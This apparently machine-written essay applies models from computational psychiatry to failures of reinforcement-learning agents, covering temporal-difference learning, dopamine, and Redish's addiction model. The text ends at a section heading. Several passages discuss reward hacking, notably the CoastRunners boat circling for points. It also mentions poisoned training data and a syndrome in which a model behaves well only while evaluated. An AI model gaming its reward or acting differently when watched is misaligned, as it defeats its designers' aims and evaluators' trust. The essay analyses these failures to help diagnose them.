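# Reward pathologies in artificial agents, classified with models from computational psychiatry

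## Reinforcement learning and computational psychiatry

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from a reward, a number that scores its behaviour. Computational psychiatry uses mathematical models to describe mental disorders as faults in learning, inference and decision-making. The two fields share much of their mathematics. For example, engineers train game-playing programs with an equation that neuroscientists also use to model dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Psychiatric researchers have altered the equation's terms to explain addiction and depression. This overlap raises the question of whether models of mental disorders can also be used to classify and predict the failures of artificial agents.

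### States, rewards and values

The learner is called an agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. At each step, the agent takes an action a in a state s, which summarizes its situation, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. The agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for a policy that maximizes total reward over the whole run, which may mean giving up reward now for more later.

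Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. Designers can set γ to 1 when a task has a known, finite length. The return, G, is the discounted sum of rewards from some point onward. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state under its present policy. A state with no reward of its own can have a high value if reward reliably follows it.

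An agent could learn values by waiting for the end of every run and averaging the returns, but it would have to remember all that time which estimates needed correcting. There is a shortcut. The return splits into the next reward plus the discounted return after it, so the true values must satisfy V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where E stands for the average over what might happen. Estimates that break this condition are wrong somewhere, and the size of the breach is the temporal-difference prediction error:

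δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms are what the agent has just obtained, namely the reward and the discounted value of the state it has reached. The last term is what it expected. The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a light comes on, a pause follows, and a drop of juice with a reward of 1 ends the trial. Both states start with a value of zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Three trials give these numbers:

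| Trial | δ on passing from light to pause | New V(light) | δ when the juice arrives | New V(pause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise and only the pause gains value. From the second trial on, value passes back to the light. With more trials the estimates settle at 1 for the pause and 0.9 for the light, and both errors go to zero. If the juice failed to come on the fourth trial, the error at that moment would be 0 − 0.875 = −0.875. The rule is therefore self-limiting: a fully predicted reward teaches nothing further. (The neuroscientist David Redish's model of addiction starts from a drug that defeats exactly this property.)

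The same update works for actions. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The softmax rule, a common way to turn these values into choices, makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). The number β sets how strongly the agent favours the better option. If two actions differ in value by 0.5, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 2 and more than 99% of the time at β = 10.

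Model-free control chooses actions by their stored values, without predicting consequences. Model-based control predicts the consequences of each action and chooses accordingly. *Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (Schulz and Dayan, 2020) describes the trade-off between them. Stored values are available immediately but change slowly, so a model-free agent can keep repeating an action that is no longer rewarded. A model-based agent adjusts as soon as it learns of a change, but predicting ahead takes time and a lot of working memory.

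### The dopamine hypothesis

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought temporal-difference learning into psychology in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn to predict. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that short bursts and dips in the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons carry the error δ.

Their main evidence came from single neurons in monkeys that had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came at the light instead. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light and with no cue in between to mark the time. The error in the worked example above follows the same pattern. It shrinks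 at the juice as training proceeds, and becomes negative there if the drop is missing. Because nothing predicts the light, the error when it appears is γV(light), which grows with training.

The theory also explains an older finding called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, and food still follows. The light already predicts the food, so δ is zero and the rat learns nothing about the sound.

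Dopamine signals explain learning from punishment less well than learning from reward. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* (Liebenow, Jones and colleagues, 2022) points out that dopamine neurons fire only about four times a second at rest. The absence of an expected reward can silence them, which leaves little room to signal that a severe injury is worse than a mild one. The paper favours models in which separate systems learn about gains and harms. It adds that human recordings show some kind of reward prediction error, but have not yet shown that it is a temporal-difference error.

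A newer challenge concerns the learning rate, α. Standard models treat α as a free parameter, so more pairings of cue and reward in an hour should mean more learning in that hour. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. With about 60 seconds between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation. With 600 seconds they needed 8.8, so the total training time was about the same. Mice given the short gaps but only six trials a day, as many as the long-gap mice, still learned slowly, so the number of trials per day does not explain the result. Learning per trial increased in proportion to the gap for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds, but this relationship weakened at an hour. No temporal-difference model that Burke and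 colleagues tried reproduced it. They prefer a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), in which the animal learns backwards, using each reward to update its estimate of how often the cue came before it.

The dispute between temporal-difference models and ANCCR remains open. In an earlier experiment, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice extra water between trials. Unannounced water weakened the response to the original cue, while extra water with its own cue left the animals' licking unchanged. Temporal-difference models could explain this once they represented the time between trials, but ANCCR could not. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a paper from ANCCR's defenders, replies that the animal may come to represent two cues for the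 same reward as one, which would preserve the response to the first. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reported that a Harvard group had found a loop of two types of neuron in mice that approximately computes the temporal-difference error, even before any training. ANCCR's author responded that this does not totally rule out the rival model.

The dispute over dopamine matters when comparing artificial agents with patients, though not for running temporal-difference learning in a program, where δ is a line of code. Any psychiatric model that places a fault in the dopamine signal is open to the same dispute, but researchers can fit a model to people's choices alone without making any claim about dopamine.

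### How language models learn from rewards

Many modern agents learn no table of values. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They treat the network's weights, written θ, as dials, and turn each one in the direction that raises expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, starts from the simplest such method, REINFORCE. For a single action its update, with a baseline b for comparison, is:

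θ ← θ + α(G − b) ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

Here π(a | s; θ) is the probability of the action taken, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in weight space that would make that action more likely. The update makes an action more probable if it did better than the baseline and less probable if it did worse. For example, a policy might have two possible answers, with one adjustable score for each, and give the correct answer a probability of 20%. If it picks the correct answer and earns a reward of 1, with a baseline of 0.2 and an α of 0.5, the update raises that answer's score by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and lowers the other's by the same amount. The probability of the correct answer then rises from 20% to about 32%. Large steps can wreck a policy, so the widely used proximal policy optimization weakens the update once the policy has moved past a set threshold.

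In a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the model as the policy. Rewards come late in training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls everything after that "post-training". The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

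With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Its score becomes the reward. Some methods learn directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. With verifiable rewards, a program scores the answer, for instance by checking a final number or running tests on code. All of these methods train the model on a stand-in for what its developers want.

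The term G − b resembles a prediction error and plays a similar role, but the baseline b need not be a value that the model has learned. In group relative policy optimization, a common method for training on verifiable rewards, the baseline is the average score of several answers to the same prompt. A model trained this way may store no explicit values, only tendencies to produce some tokens rather than others. If so, a disorder that psychiatrists explain by an inflated V(s) has no obvious counterpart in the model, unless researchers can find something inside the network that functions as a value.

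### Weights and context

Training changes a model's weights, but in ordinary deployment the developer leaves them fixed, so conversations do not update them. The context does change from moment to moment, and it consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any tools, and the model's own earlier output. *Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction for agents in general, between an internal state that changes at every step and policy parameters that change more slowly, if at all.

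The context can alter a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its weights. For example, a model may bet differently after ten recorded losses than after ten wins. This is an in-context state, and it ends when the text is removed. A lasting state is a change in the weights, so it reappears in new conversations. Some products save notes and add them to later conversations, which can prolong an in-context state for weeks without changing the weights. If developers train on old conversations, an effect that began in the context may end up in the weights.

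People have no such clean division. A run of losses at a casino changes what a gambler is thinking about and, to some degree, the connections in the gambler's brain, and nobody can clear the thoughts while keeping the changed connections. Psychiatric models of slow change through repeated experience therefore correspond most directly to training. A deployed model that reads a record of its choices and their results may still choose as if it were updating values with some learning rate. The pattern of choices alone does not show whether anything like V ← V + αδ happens inside it, so that has to be tested by experiment.

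### What computational psychiatry does

Psychiatrists mostly diagnose from what patients report and clinicians observe, using the categories of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5). Liebenow and colleagues note that these categories rest on symptoms rather than on measurable physiological markers. Computational psychiatry tries to identify the processes underlying the symptoms. In 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had already suggested that disorders such as schizophrenia might lie in how the brain processes information, with no visible damage to its tissue.

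*Computational psychiatry*, the report of a 2017 workshop of the US National Institute of Mental Health, divides the field into theory-driven and data-driven approaches, though it adds that they overlap. Theory-driven work starts from a model of how people learn or decide. A volunteer makes perhaps two hundred choices between options that give rewards at different rates, and the researcher looks for the learning rate and β that make those choices most probable under the model. The researcher can then compare the estimates between patients and healthy volunteers, and can also compare rival models. Data-driven work starts from a large set of records, such as brain scans, and uses statistics or machine learning to find groups of patients or predict who will respond to a drug, with little or no theory of the disorder.

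Only theory-driven computational psychiatry carries over readily to machines. A classifier trained on brain scans can't be applied to a language model, but a learning rate or a discount factor means the same thing in a person and a program. Different parameters can still be easy to confuse. Someone who keeps missing the better of two options might have a low learning rate (α) or a low inverse temperature (β), which makes choices more random. More practice helps to separate the two, because a slow learner eventually catches up, while a person with a low β keeps choosing erratically even after learning the odds.

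### From patients to machines

Early programs imitated psychiatric patients. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues gave practising psychotherapists printed dialogues, half with real patients and half with a program, and the therapists could not pick out the real patients better than chance. Researchers began treating a machine's own failures as disorders much later. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) expected advanced AI to become too complex for engineers to verify formally. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, they built on a few earlier, mostly philosophical papers and proposed borrowing the methods of psychiatry, which already deals with a system that nobody fully understands.

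Their programme had three parts: modelling, diagnosis and treatment. To diagnose an agent, they would first detect statistical deviations in its behaviour, then identify the disorder from a catalogue of machine disorders similar to the DSM. For treatment, they suggested "correctional training", or retraining the agent in controlled settings, and manipulating its reward signal from outside, which they compared to medication. They preferred both to a reset, which would erase anything useful the agent had learned.

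The paper by Behzadan and colleagues is a research agenda with no experiments, and some of its parallels are loose. For example, it suggests that a run of extremely negative rewards could give an agent depression or post-traumatic stress, but doesn't specify which term of the learning rule would go wrong. Temporal-difference learning was also developed before researchers used it to explain dopamine signals, whereas the paper claims that dopamine inspired the algorithm.

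Two years later, Schulz and Dayan gave a better reason in *iScience* to expect people and machines to share failures. Choosing well over the long run in an uncertain, changing world takes more computation than any agent can perform, so people and machines must use shortcuts, each of which fails in some situations. Schulz and Dayan sort the failures by whether an agent solves the wrong problem, solves the right problem badly, or applies habits learned in the wrong environment.

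One of Schulz and Dayan's cases shows how a sensible adaptation can later cause harm. A child who grows up where promised rewards seldom arrive learns to take what is available now. If the child later moves somewhere reliable but never waits, the child will not discover that waiting is now worthwhile. A reinforcement-learning agent runs the same risk, because its own choices determine what it can learn from. Schulz and Dayan suggest changing the agent's experience, since they regard editing the weights of a large network by hand as futile.

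Schulz and Dayan set emotion aside, so their scheme leaves out distress, which is central to many human diagnoses. Their machine examples range from trading algorithms that shut down in a volatile market to Tay, a chatbot that turned offensive after learning from its users. No one fitted a model of a disorder to an agent's choices in any of these examples. Schulz and Dayan imagine a diagnostic manual for computers that could start from mechanisms, whereas the human manual had to start from symptoms. They still expect it to keep some of the old statistical grouping, because large networks and the data that shape them are so complex.

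## What counts as a reward pathology and how to classify it

A reward pathology is a persistent failure caused by an agent's reward, its valuation, its learning from reward or its control of action. A failure is persistent if it continues after the agent has had enough experience to do better. Most failures of AI systems do not meet this definition. A single mistake does not, because even a healthy agent makes mistakes. For example, an agent that chooses by the softmax rule sometimes takes the worse of two options.

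Lack of ability is harder to rule out. If an agent never reaches the exit of a maze, it may be unable to find the way, or it may have nothing to gain by leaving. Engineers can check by training a copy of its network with a large reward at the exit. If the copy learns the route, the original network could have learned it too.

A fault caused by an outside attack counts as a reward pathology only if it stays in the agent after the attack ends. Schulz and Dayan mention adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network fail. These failures don't qualify because they end when the altered input is gone. An attacker who corrupts the training data, however, can leave a fault in the weights that appears with ordinary inputs too. Such a fault can qualify despite its outside cause, just as psychiatry includes heroin addiction even though the drug comes from outside the body.

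### Wrong problem, wrong environment, wrong solution

Schulz and Dayan took their three kinds of failure from a 2015 paper on psychiatry by Quentin Huys and colleagues. One kind is solving the wrong problem, in which an agent pursues a harmful goal, however well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment gives a machine example, an AI that turns the Earth and then parts of space into factories because its only goal is to make paperclips. The human example is anxiety, in which someone whose overriding aim is to avoid any chance of catastrophe will take precautions that look unreasonable to others but serve that aim.

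An agent is in the wrong environment when tendencies that suit another setting make it fail. A 1986 experiment put chicks in front of a cup of food that retreated at twice their speed when they walked towards it and came towards them when they walked away. Chicks approach food automatically, which works almost everywhere else but failed here. Some language-processing models similarly treated one sentence as the negation of another merely because it contained an extra word, since most negations in their training data had an added "not".

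An agent reaches the wrong solution when its goal and tendencies are suitable but its calculation is inadequate. People who stop thinking through the possibilities early, to save time and energy, end up with biased estimates, and a program that stops early can too. This category also includes a model-free agent that repeats an action after it no longer brings a reward.

These kinds can overlap. A reward may match the designers' aims during training but not in a new setting, in which case the agent has both the wrong problem and the wrong environment. Schulz and Dayan acknowledge that separating the kinds in general will take much more work.

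### The boat that would not finish

A well-known case from 2016 is easier to classify. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they returned. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

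By elimination, the boat's circling is a case of the wrong problem, because the designers wanted the boat to race but rewarded it for points. The circling was a stable strategy rather than a single error, and nobody had interfered with the game. The agent steered well enough to hit moving targets on time, so it probably did not lack skill, although only retraining it with a reward for progress would prove that it could finish. The environment had not changed, since the agent failed in the same game it had trained on. The agent also outscored people who finished the race, so it had not failed to learn what was rewarded.

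An example with invented numbers shows why the diagnosis matters. Suppose that circling earns 3 points every 10 steps indefinitely, while finishing takes 100 steps, earns 50 points once and ends the game. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, circling is worth about 28 points at the start and finishing about 18. No other discount factor makes finishing the better choice, so an engineer could not fix this boat by making it less short-sighted. If finishing earns 100 points instead, an agent with γ = 0.99 will finish, because finishing is now worth about 37 points against 28 for circling. An agent with γ = 0.95 will still circle, because at that discount factor circling is worth about 4.5 points and finishing about 0.6. The two circling boats behave the same way, but the first needs a different reward and the second needs a longer time horizon.

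The boat's behaviour also resembles a compulsion, since it is repetitive and continues despite damage. If the designers made the targets worthless, a trained policy that does not predict consequences would probably keep circling until further training changed it. The policy would therefore fail an outcome devaluation test, as a person acting from habit does. Habit would explain why the boat kept circling after the targets stopped giving points, but not why it started.

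### Is anything in the boat broken?

One could object that the boat has no pathology, because it learned exactly the behaviour its reward reinforced. This objection has three premises: a thing is disordered only if one of its parts fails to do its job, the job of a reinforcement-learning agent is to maximise its reward, and the boat did maximise its reward.

The premise about the boat is close enough to the truth. Nobody showed that the boat got the highest possible score, but it was certainly not failing by the game's scoring.

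The premise about the agent's job applies to the learning algorithm but not to the whole system. Designers write a reward function to achieve some other aim, in this case a boat that races. The reward function is a part of the system meant to represent that aim, and it did so badly.

Judging an agent only by what it maximises is also difficult, because every pattern of behaviour is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. People's rewards are not written down, so by this argument nobody could be called addicted, since a heavy drinker might simply value drink that much. A simulated agent is easier to judge because its code specifies the reward, and an engineer can check how well the agent maximises it. A trained language model falls somewhere between the two, because its developers know which reward they used but not what goals,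 if any, the weights now contain.

The remaining premise, that disorder requires a broken part, conflicts with a leading account of mental disorder. Jerome Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, explains dysfunction as a system not working as it was meant to, and harm as a matter of what a society chooses to change. His example is the brain's mu-opioid receptors, which signal pleasure and respond to heroin even though they did not evolve to do so. A receptor that responds to heroin is working normally given its chemistry, and the dysfunction lies in the larger system that now treats heroin as good.

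Harm and dysfunction can occur separately. Redish gives tribal war as an example of great harm that probably reflects the natural evolution of human behaviour, and synaesthesia, in which one sense triggers another, as an example of harmless dysfunction. Similarly, a video recommender built to maximise viewing time might keep teenagers awake until three in the morning while working as intended. The boat failed at its purpose and hurt nobody, so by Wakefield's standard it had a dysfunction but no disorder.

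A reward pathology, as defined above, requires a failure but not harm. This follows Redish's advice to separate the science of why an agent continues a behaviour from the decision to change it. The objection is right that the boat's learning rule needs no repair. More training on the same reward would only make the boat better at circling.

### Who sets the standard of health

For people, Wakefield's account defines function by evolution and harm by social values. A machine's designers can say what they meant it to do, so dysfunction should be easier to establish in a machine than in a patient. Choosing a machine's goals is also part of a designer's job, whereas a psychiatrist who dictated what a patient ought to want would be overstepping.

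But designers can be vague, disagree with users or want something harmful. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), a catalogue of machine disorders, measures health against "normative machine coherence", meaning reliable adherence to a system's intended operation, goals and ethical constraints. These criteria conflict in the case of the video recommender, because the system does what its owner intended and that intention is harmful. The catalogue's definition does not settle which criterion prevails, so someone has to decide.

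A statistical norm would avoid relying on anyone's intentions. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, compared the internal activity of three small language models and found a problem he calls baseline bias. Gemma spread its processing evenly across its layers, while Llama did nearly all of it in the first two layers of one type. Whether Llama looks pathological or Gemma looks wasteful depends on which model is the standard. Jeong instead compares each model with itself before and after a change. He disturbed ten components of Gemma in three ways each, and its predicted next word stayed the same all 30 times.

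Comparing an agent with its own baseline can reveal a fault that training or damage introduces later, but not one that was there from the start. The boat circled because of the only reward it had ever had, so this comparison would show nothing wrong. To see the fault, an observer has to know that the boat was supposed to race.

### Classifying by symptom

A catalogue can group failures by what they look like or by what causes them. Grouping by symptom requires only observation, so it can begin before anyone understands the system. *Psychopathia Machinalis* groups by symptom and lists 32 dysfunctions on seven axes, which cover failures of knowing (epistemic), of reasoning (cognitive), of following human intent (alignment), of self-description (ontological), of using tools, of resisting harmful ideas (memetic) and of keeping to given values (revaluation). The paper describes its psychiatric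 terms as analogies and does not claim that machines suffer.

The catalogue's two contributors first reviewed research on AI failures and on human psychology. They then collected public reports of strange behaviour from laboratories, journalists and users, and looked for recurring patterns. They organised these patterns into categories modelled on psychiatric diagnosis. Finally, they revised the categories, keeping only those that were persistent, impaired the system and had a distinct, plausible cause.

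They tested the result on 12 colleagues, who read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, a rater gave the group's most common answer 83.8% of the time. Twelve people guessing at random would reach about 48% on this measure, because each person's guess helps determine the most common answer. One pair of self-described experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement is one in three, they agreed on 16 of the 20 cases.

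The result is well above chance, but the task was easy. The raters chose from three diagnoses instead of 32, and some of the descriptions nearly contained the answer. One described a Google chatbot, LaMDA, "expressing fear of deletion", and one of the choices was "Existential Anxiety (Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted)". The cases also included a software bug that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, although the catalogue's definition excludes simple bugs. The test shows that people can match a description to a label, but not whether the labels identify distinct faults.

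Auto-GPT was an early program that let a language model work through tasks unattended, and users reported that it repeated the same steps and ran up large bills. One of the three labels to choose from was "Obsessive-Computational Disorder", defined as getting stuck in useless, repetitive loops. A program might loop because the record of its earlier steps no longer fits in its context, because nobody gave it a rule for stopping, or because training rewarded activity. This label covers all three causes, but each needs a different repair. The catalogue lists reward hacking only as a possible cause of "Terminal Value Rebinding", a disorder in which a system gradually changes the meaning of its goals.

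Jeong classifies a trait as a disorder only if it meets four conditions adapted from the DSM-5's treatment of personality disorders. The pattern must appear in many contexts, resist adjustment to the situation, impair performance and cause harm. He then grades each finding by where it occurred. A finding from an experiment shows only a vulnerability, one from limited deployment supports a provisional disorder, and only a finding from unrestricted use can confirm a disorder.

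Jeong adopted this grading after correcting his own mistake. In a simulated economy where agents traded and competed for resources, the language model Mistral 7B survived 95% of the time when instructed to act as a citizen and 15% when instructed to act as a merchant. Jeong first classified this sensitivity to role as a disorder. He later reclassified it as a trait, because a stress test shows how a model can behave under pressure but gives little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. By the same rule, the boat would have only a vulnerability.

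*Model Medicine* gives formal criteria for five syndromes, including conflict between a model's instructions and its dispositions, good behaviour that lasts only while someone is evaluating the model, and rigidity that prevents adaptation. Each entry lists required features, alternative explanations to rule out and similar syndromes. Jeong expects this format to lead independent examiners to the same diagnosis, but he had applied the criteria to only one case report. If a model misbehaves and its internal activity looks normal, he suspects its instructions or environment instead of its weights. This inference is uncertain because the tools for inspecting internal activity may miss a fault in the weights.

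### Classifying by cause

Grouping pathologies by cause means using a theory of how decisions work to identify where the process could go wrong. Redish, Steve Jensen and Adam Johnson did this for addiction in 2008. They reviewed the existing theories and concluded that each described a different vulnerability in the same decision-making system. They listed ten.

Two of the ten vulnerabilities concern the body's internal balance. A drug can push the body away from its preferred state, or it can shift the state that the body tries to maintain. A third is a pleasure-like signal that the drug produces. Planning can go wrong because a person overvalues an expected outcome, searches badly through the consequences of an action, or mistakes one kind of situation for another. The habit system can also overvalue an action, and the balance between planning and habit can shift. The last two are discounting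 the future too fast and learning at an altered rate.

All ten faults can lead to the same observable behaviour, which is why Redish calls addiction a symptom and not a disease. A teenager who smokes because he wrongly believes it will impress girls is making a planning error, because he has misjudged the outcome. Someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is also planning, since the robbery is not a well-practised habit. Knowing that a person has used a drug for years does not reveal which fault is responsible, and Redish argues that finding it requires specially designed tests.

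The choice of test can reverse which reward an animal appears to prefer. In one kind of experiment, rats press a lever for a reward, and the number of presses required doubles each time, from one to two to four and eventually to about a thousand. Rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin, an artificial sweetener. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats a direct choice between two levers, they reliably took the saccharin. Redish proposes that the rising requirement engages the habit system, a direct choice engages the planning system, and the two systems value cocaine differently. An evaluator who measured only an AI agent's persistence, or only its choices between options, could be misled in the same way.

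*Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes*, a paper about treating addiction with alternative rewards, counts an imbalance between a "hot" impulsive system and a "cold" rational one as only one of several possible failures behind addiction. A popular simpler theory blames addiction on that imbalance alone. The longer list allows finer predictions, but it also makes it easier to explain any result afterwards by choosing a suitable failure. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), a reply to their critics, Redish and his co-authors accepted that further work was needed to show whether the list would help identify and treat particular groups of patients.

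One criticism of the list matters especially for artificial agents. In *Linking addictions to everyday habits and plans*, Neal and Wood (2008) criticized the list for attributing faults in habit and planning almost entirely to the effects of drugs on the brain, when ordinary psychological factors can disrupt both systems. Artificial agents don't take drugs, so if the list applies to them at all, the faults must come from ordinary learning or a badly designed reward.

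Addiction specialists broadly agree on which functions to examine. *A transdiagnostic dimensional approach towards a neuropsychological assessment for addiction* polled 44 of them in three rounds, starting from 39 functions in a framework published by the US National Institute of Mental Health. At least 80% rated seven functions as primary, including reward valuation, reward learning and habit, as well as compulsivity, which the experts had added to the list. The poll records what specialists consider important, so it can't show that the functions fail separately in patients.

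### Six places to look for a fault

A list for machines can be shorter. It can omit the two vulnerabilities about bodily balance if the agent has no body to regulate. It can also omit pleasure, because the equations of a standard reinforcement-learning agent contain rewards and values but no term for enjoyment. Pleasure does matter in patients. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* separates wanting a drug from liking it, because cues can trigger strong craving even when the drug brings less pleasure. For machines, it is useful to add reward sensitivity, which is needed to describe anhedonia (the loss of interest or pleasure in things), and the experience an agent gathers, which matters in cases like Schulz and Dayan's child who never waits.

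Slow learning and low reward sensitivity can be hard to tell apart at first. Suppose an agent starts with V = 0 and updates its value by V ← V + α(ρr − V), where α is its learning rate, ρ is its reward sensitivity, and every reward r is 1. After one trial, a slow learner with α = 0.1 and ρ = 1 has a value of 0.1, and so does an insensitive learner with α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2. After 20 trials, the slow learner has reached 0.88, while the insensitive one has leveled off at 0.2.

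More trials cannot always separate two parameters. If values start at zero, they are proportional to the reward sensitivity ρ, and the softmax rule multiplies them by the inverse temperature β. Choices therefore depend only on the product ρβ, so they cannot show whether an agent cares little about reward (low ρ) or chooses erratically (low β). To tell these apart, a researcher has to read the values inside the agent or add something to the task that ρ does not scale, such as a fixed penalty for effort.

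Some of the tests below also require retraining. An evaluator who can prompt a finished language model but cannot retrain it can run those tests only on the model's in-context state.

| Fault site | Expected symptom | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted, or its prediction error stays positive for a reward it already expects | Correct the reward, change nothing else and retrain from the beginning. The failure should disappear |
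| Reward sensitivity | Preference for the better option stays weak even after long training | Enlarge all the rewards. Preferences should become normal, with a fixed effort cost included to rule out erratic choice |
| Learning rate | If too low, the agent is slow to respond when the odds change. If too high, it switches after a single unlucky result | Swap which option pays and count the trials before the agent switches. A slow learner catches up eventually |
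| Time horizon | The agent takes a small early reward over a larger late one | Vary only the delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent should prefer 2 points to an immediate 1 point if the wait is 6 steps, but not if it is 7 |
| Planning versus habit | The agent keeps working for an outcome that has become worthless | Make the outcome worthless away from the task, then watch the agent's first choices before it gets any new feedback. A planner stops at once |
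| Experience gathered | The agent never tries an option that has improved | Make it try the neglected option several times. If it then keeps choosing that option, its learning was intact |

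## Addiction as a reward signal that learning cannot correct

In temporal-difference learning, a reward stops teaching once the learner fully expects it. Addictive drugs may get around this limit, because many of them raise dopamine chemically whether or not the person expected the dose. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, turned this idea into an equation in 2004. He supposed that a drug brings an ordinary reward, r, and also a surge of dopamine, D, which no amount of expectation can cancel:

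δ = max{r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D}

The first expression in the braces is the usual prediction error with D added. The learner uses whichever expression is larger, so the error after a dose never falls below D. (Redish also discounts r for the time spent waiting, which makes no difference here.)

### A value that never settles

Suppose one action leads to the drug and ends the trial, so V(s′) is zero. The learning rate α is 0.1, the reward r is 1 and D is 0.5. As long as V is below 1, the error is 1.5 − V, the same as for an ordinary reward of 1.5. On the 11th visit V passes 1. The usual error, 1 − V, is now negative, so the model's error stays at its floor, D, and each later visit adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the value.

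| Visits | Value of the drug | Value of an ordinary reward of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 2.98 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 5.48 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 50.48 | 1.50 |

Without the floor, D would just be extra reward. The error would be 1.5 − V on every visit, so the value would level off at 1.5. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) likewise note in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* that without the maximum in Redish's equation, the drug's value becomes stable after a few learning steps.

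Redish's simulated agent chooses actions in proportion to their values. If the alternative to the drug is worth 3, the agent in the example takes the drug about a third of the time after 20 visits, 65% of the time after 100 and 94% after 1,000. With an ordinary reward of 1.5 in place of the drug, the share would stay at a third. In Redish's own simulations, the ordinary reward r was 1 and the surge D was only 0.025, so r accounted for nearly all of the drug's early appeal and D mattered only after long use. Casual use can therefore become compulsive without any change in how the brain responds to the drug.

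The drug's growing value also makes an experienced user less sensitive to price. When Redish raised the cost of both rewards in his simulation, drug consumption fell about half as steeply as consumption of the natural reward. The "rational addiction" theory of the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy holds that addicts make the best choice they can, given how little they care about the distant future. Redish argues that under this theory, demand for drugs should respond to price much as demand for other goods does. His model also implies that paying people to stay off a drug will work best early, before the drug's value to them exceeds the payment.

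### Where the equation goes wrong

Redish thought it highly unlikely that a value in the brain could grow forever, so he tried multiplying r and D by 0.99 after every dose. This kept all the values finite and left his other results much the same. In the example above, it would make the drug's value level off at about 5.4. Dezfouli and colleagues object that the extra factor has no clear use in making decisions.

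The floor also prevents the learner from learning from punishment that follows the drug. If the drug leads straight to a state worth −10, the usual error on the first visit is 1 − 10 = −9, but the learner still uses +0.5 and values the drug more than before. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, point out that this contradicts experiments in which punishment deters animals that have had only limited access to a drug. A punishment that comes before the drug still lowers the value of seeking it in the normal way. Dezfouli and colleagues kept the floor in their own model but doubted the prediction that later punishment has no effect. They suggested that a softer rule might replace the maximum, or that punishment might act through a pathway that does not involve dopamine.

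The model also makes recovery too easy. If the drug stops coming, D disappears and the value decays like any other. A value of 50 that took 1,000 visits to build would fall below 1 after 38 unrewarded visits. People, however, relapse long after they have stopped, and Redish acknowledged that temporal-difference models handle this badly even for natural rewards.

### Telling the fault from a large reward

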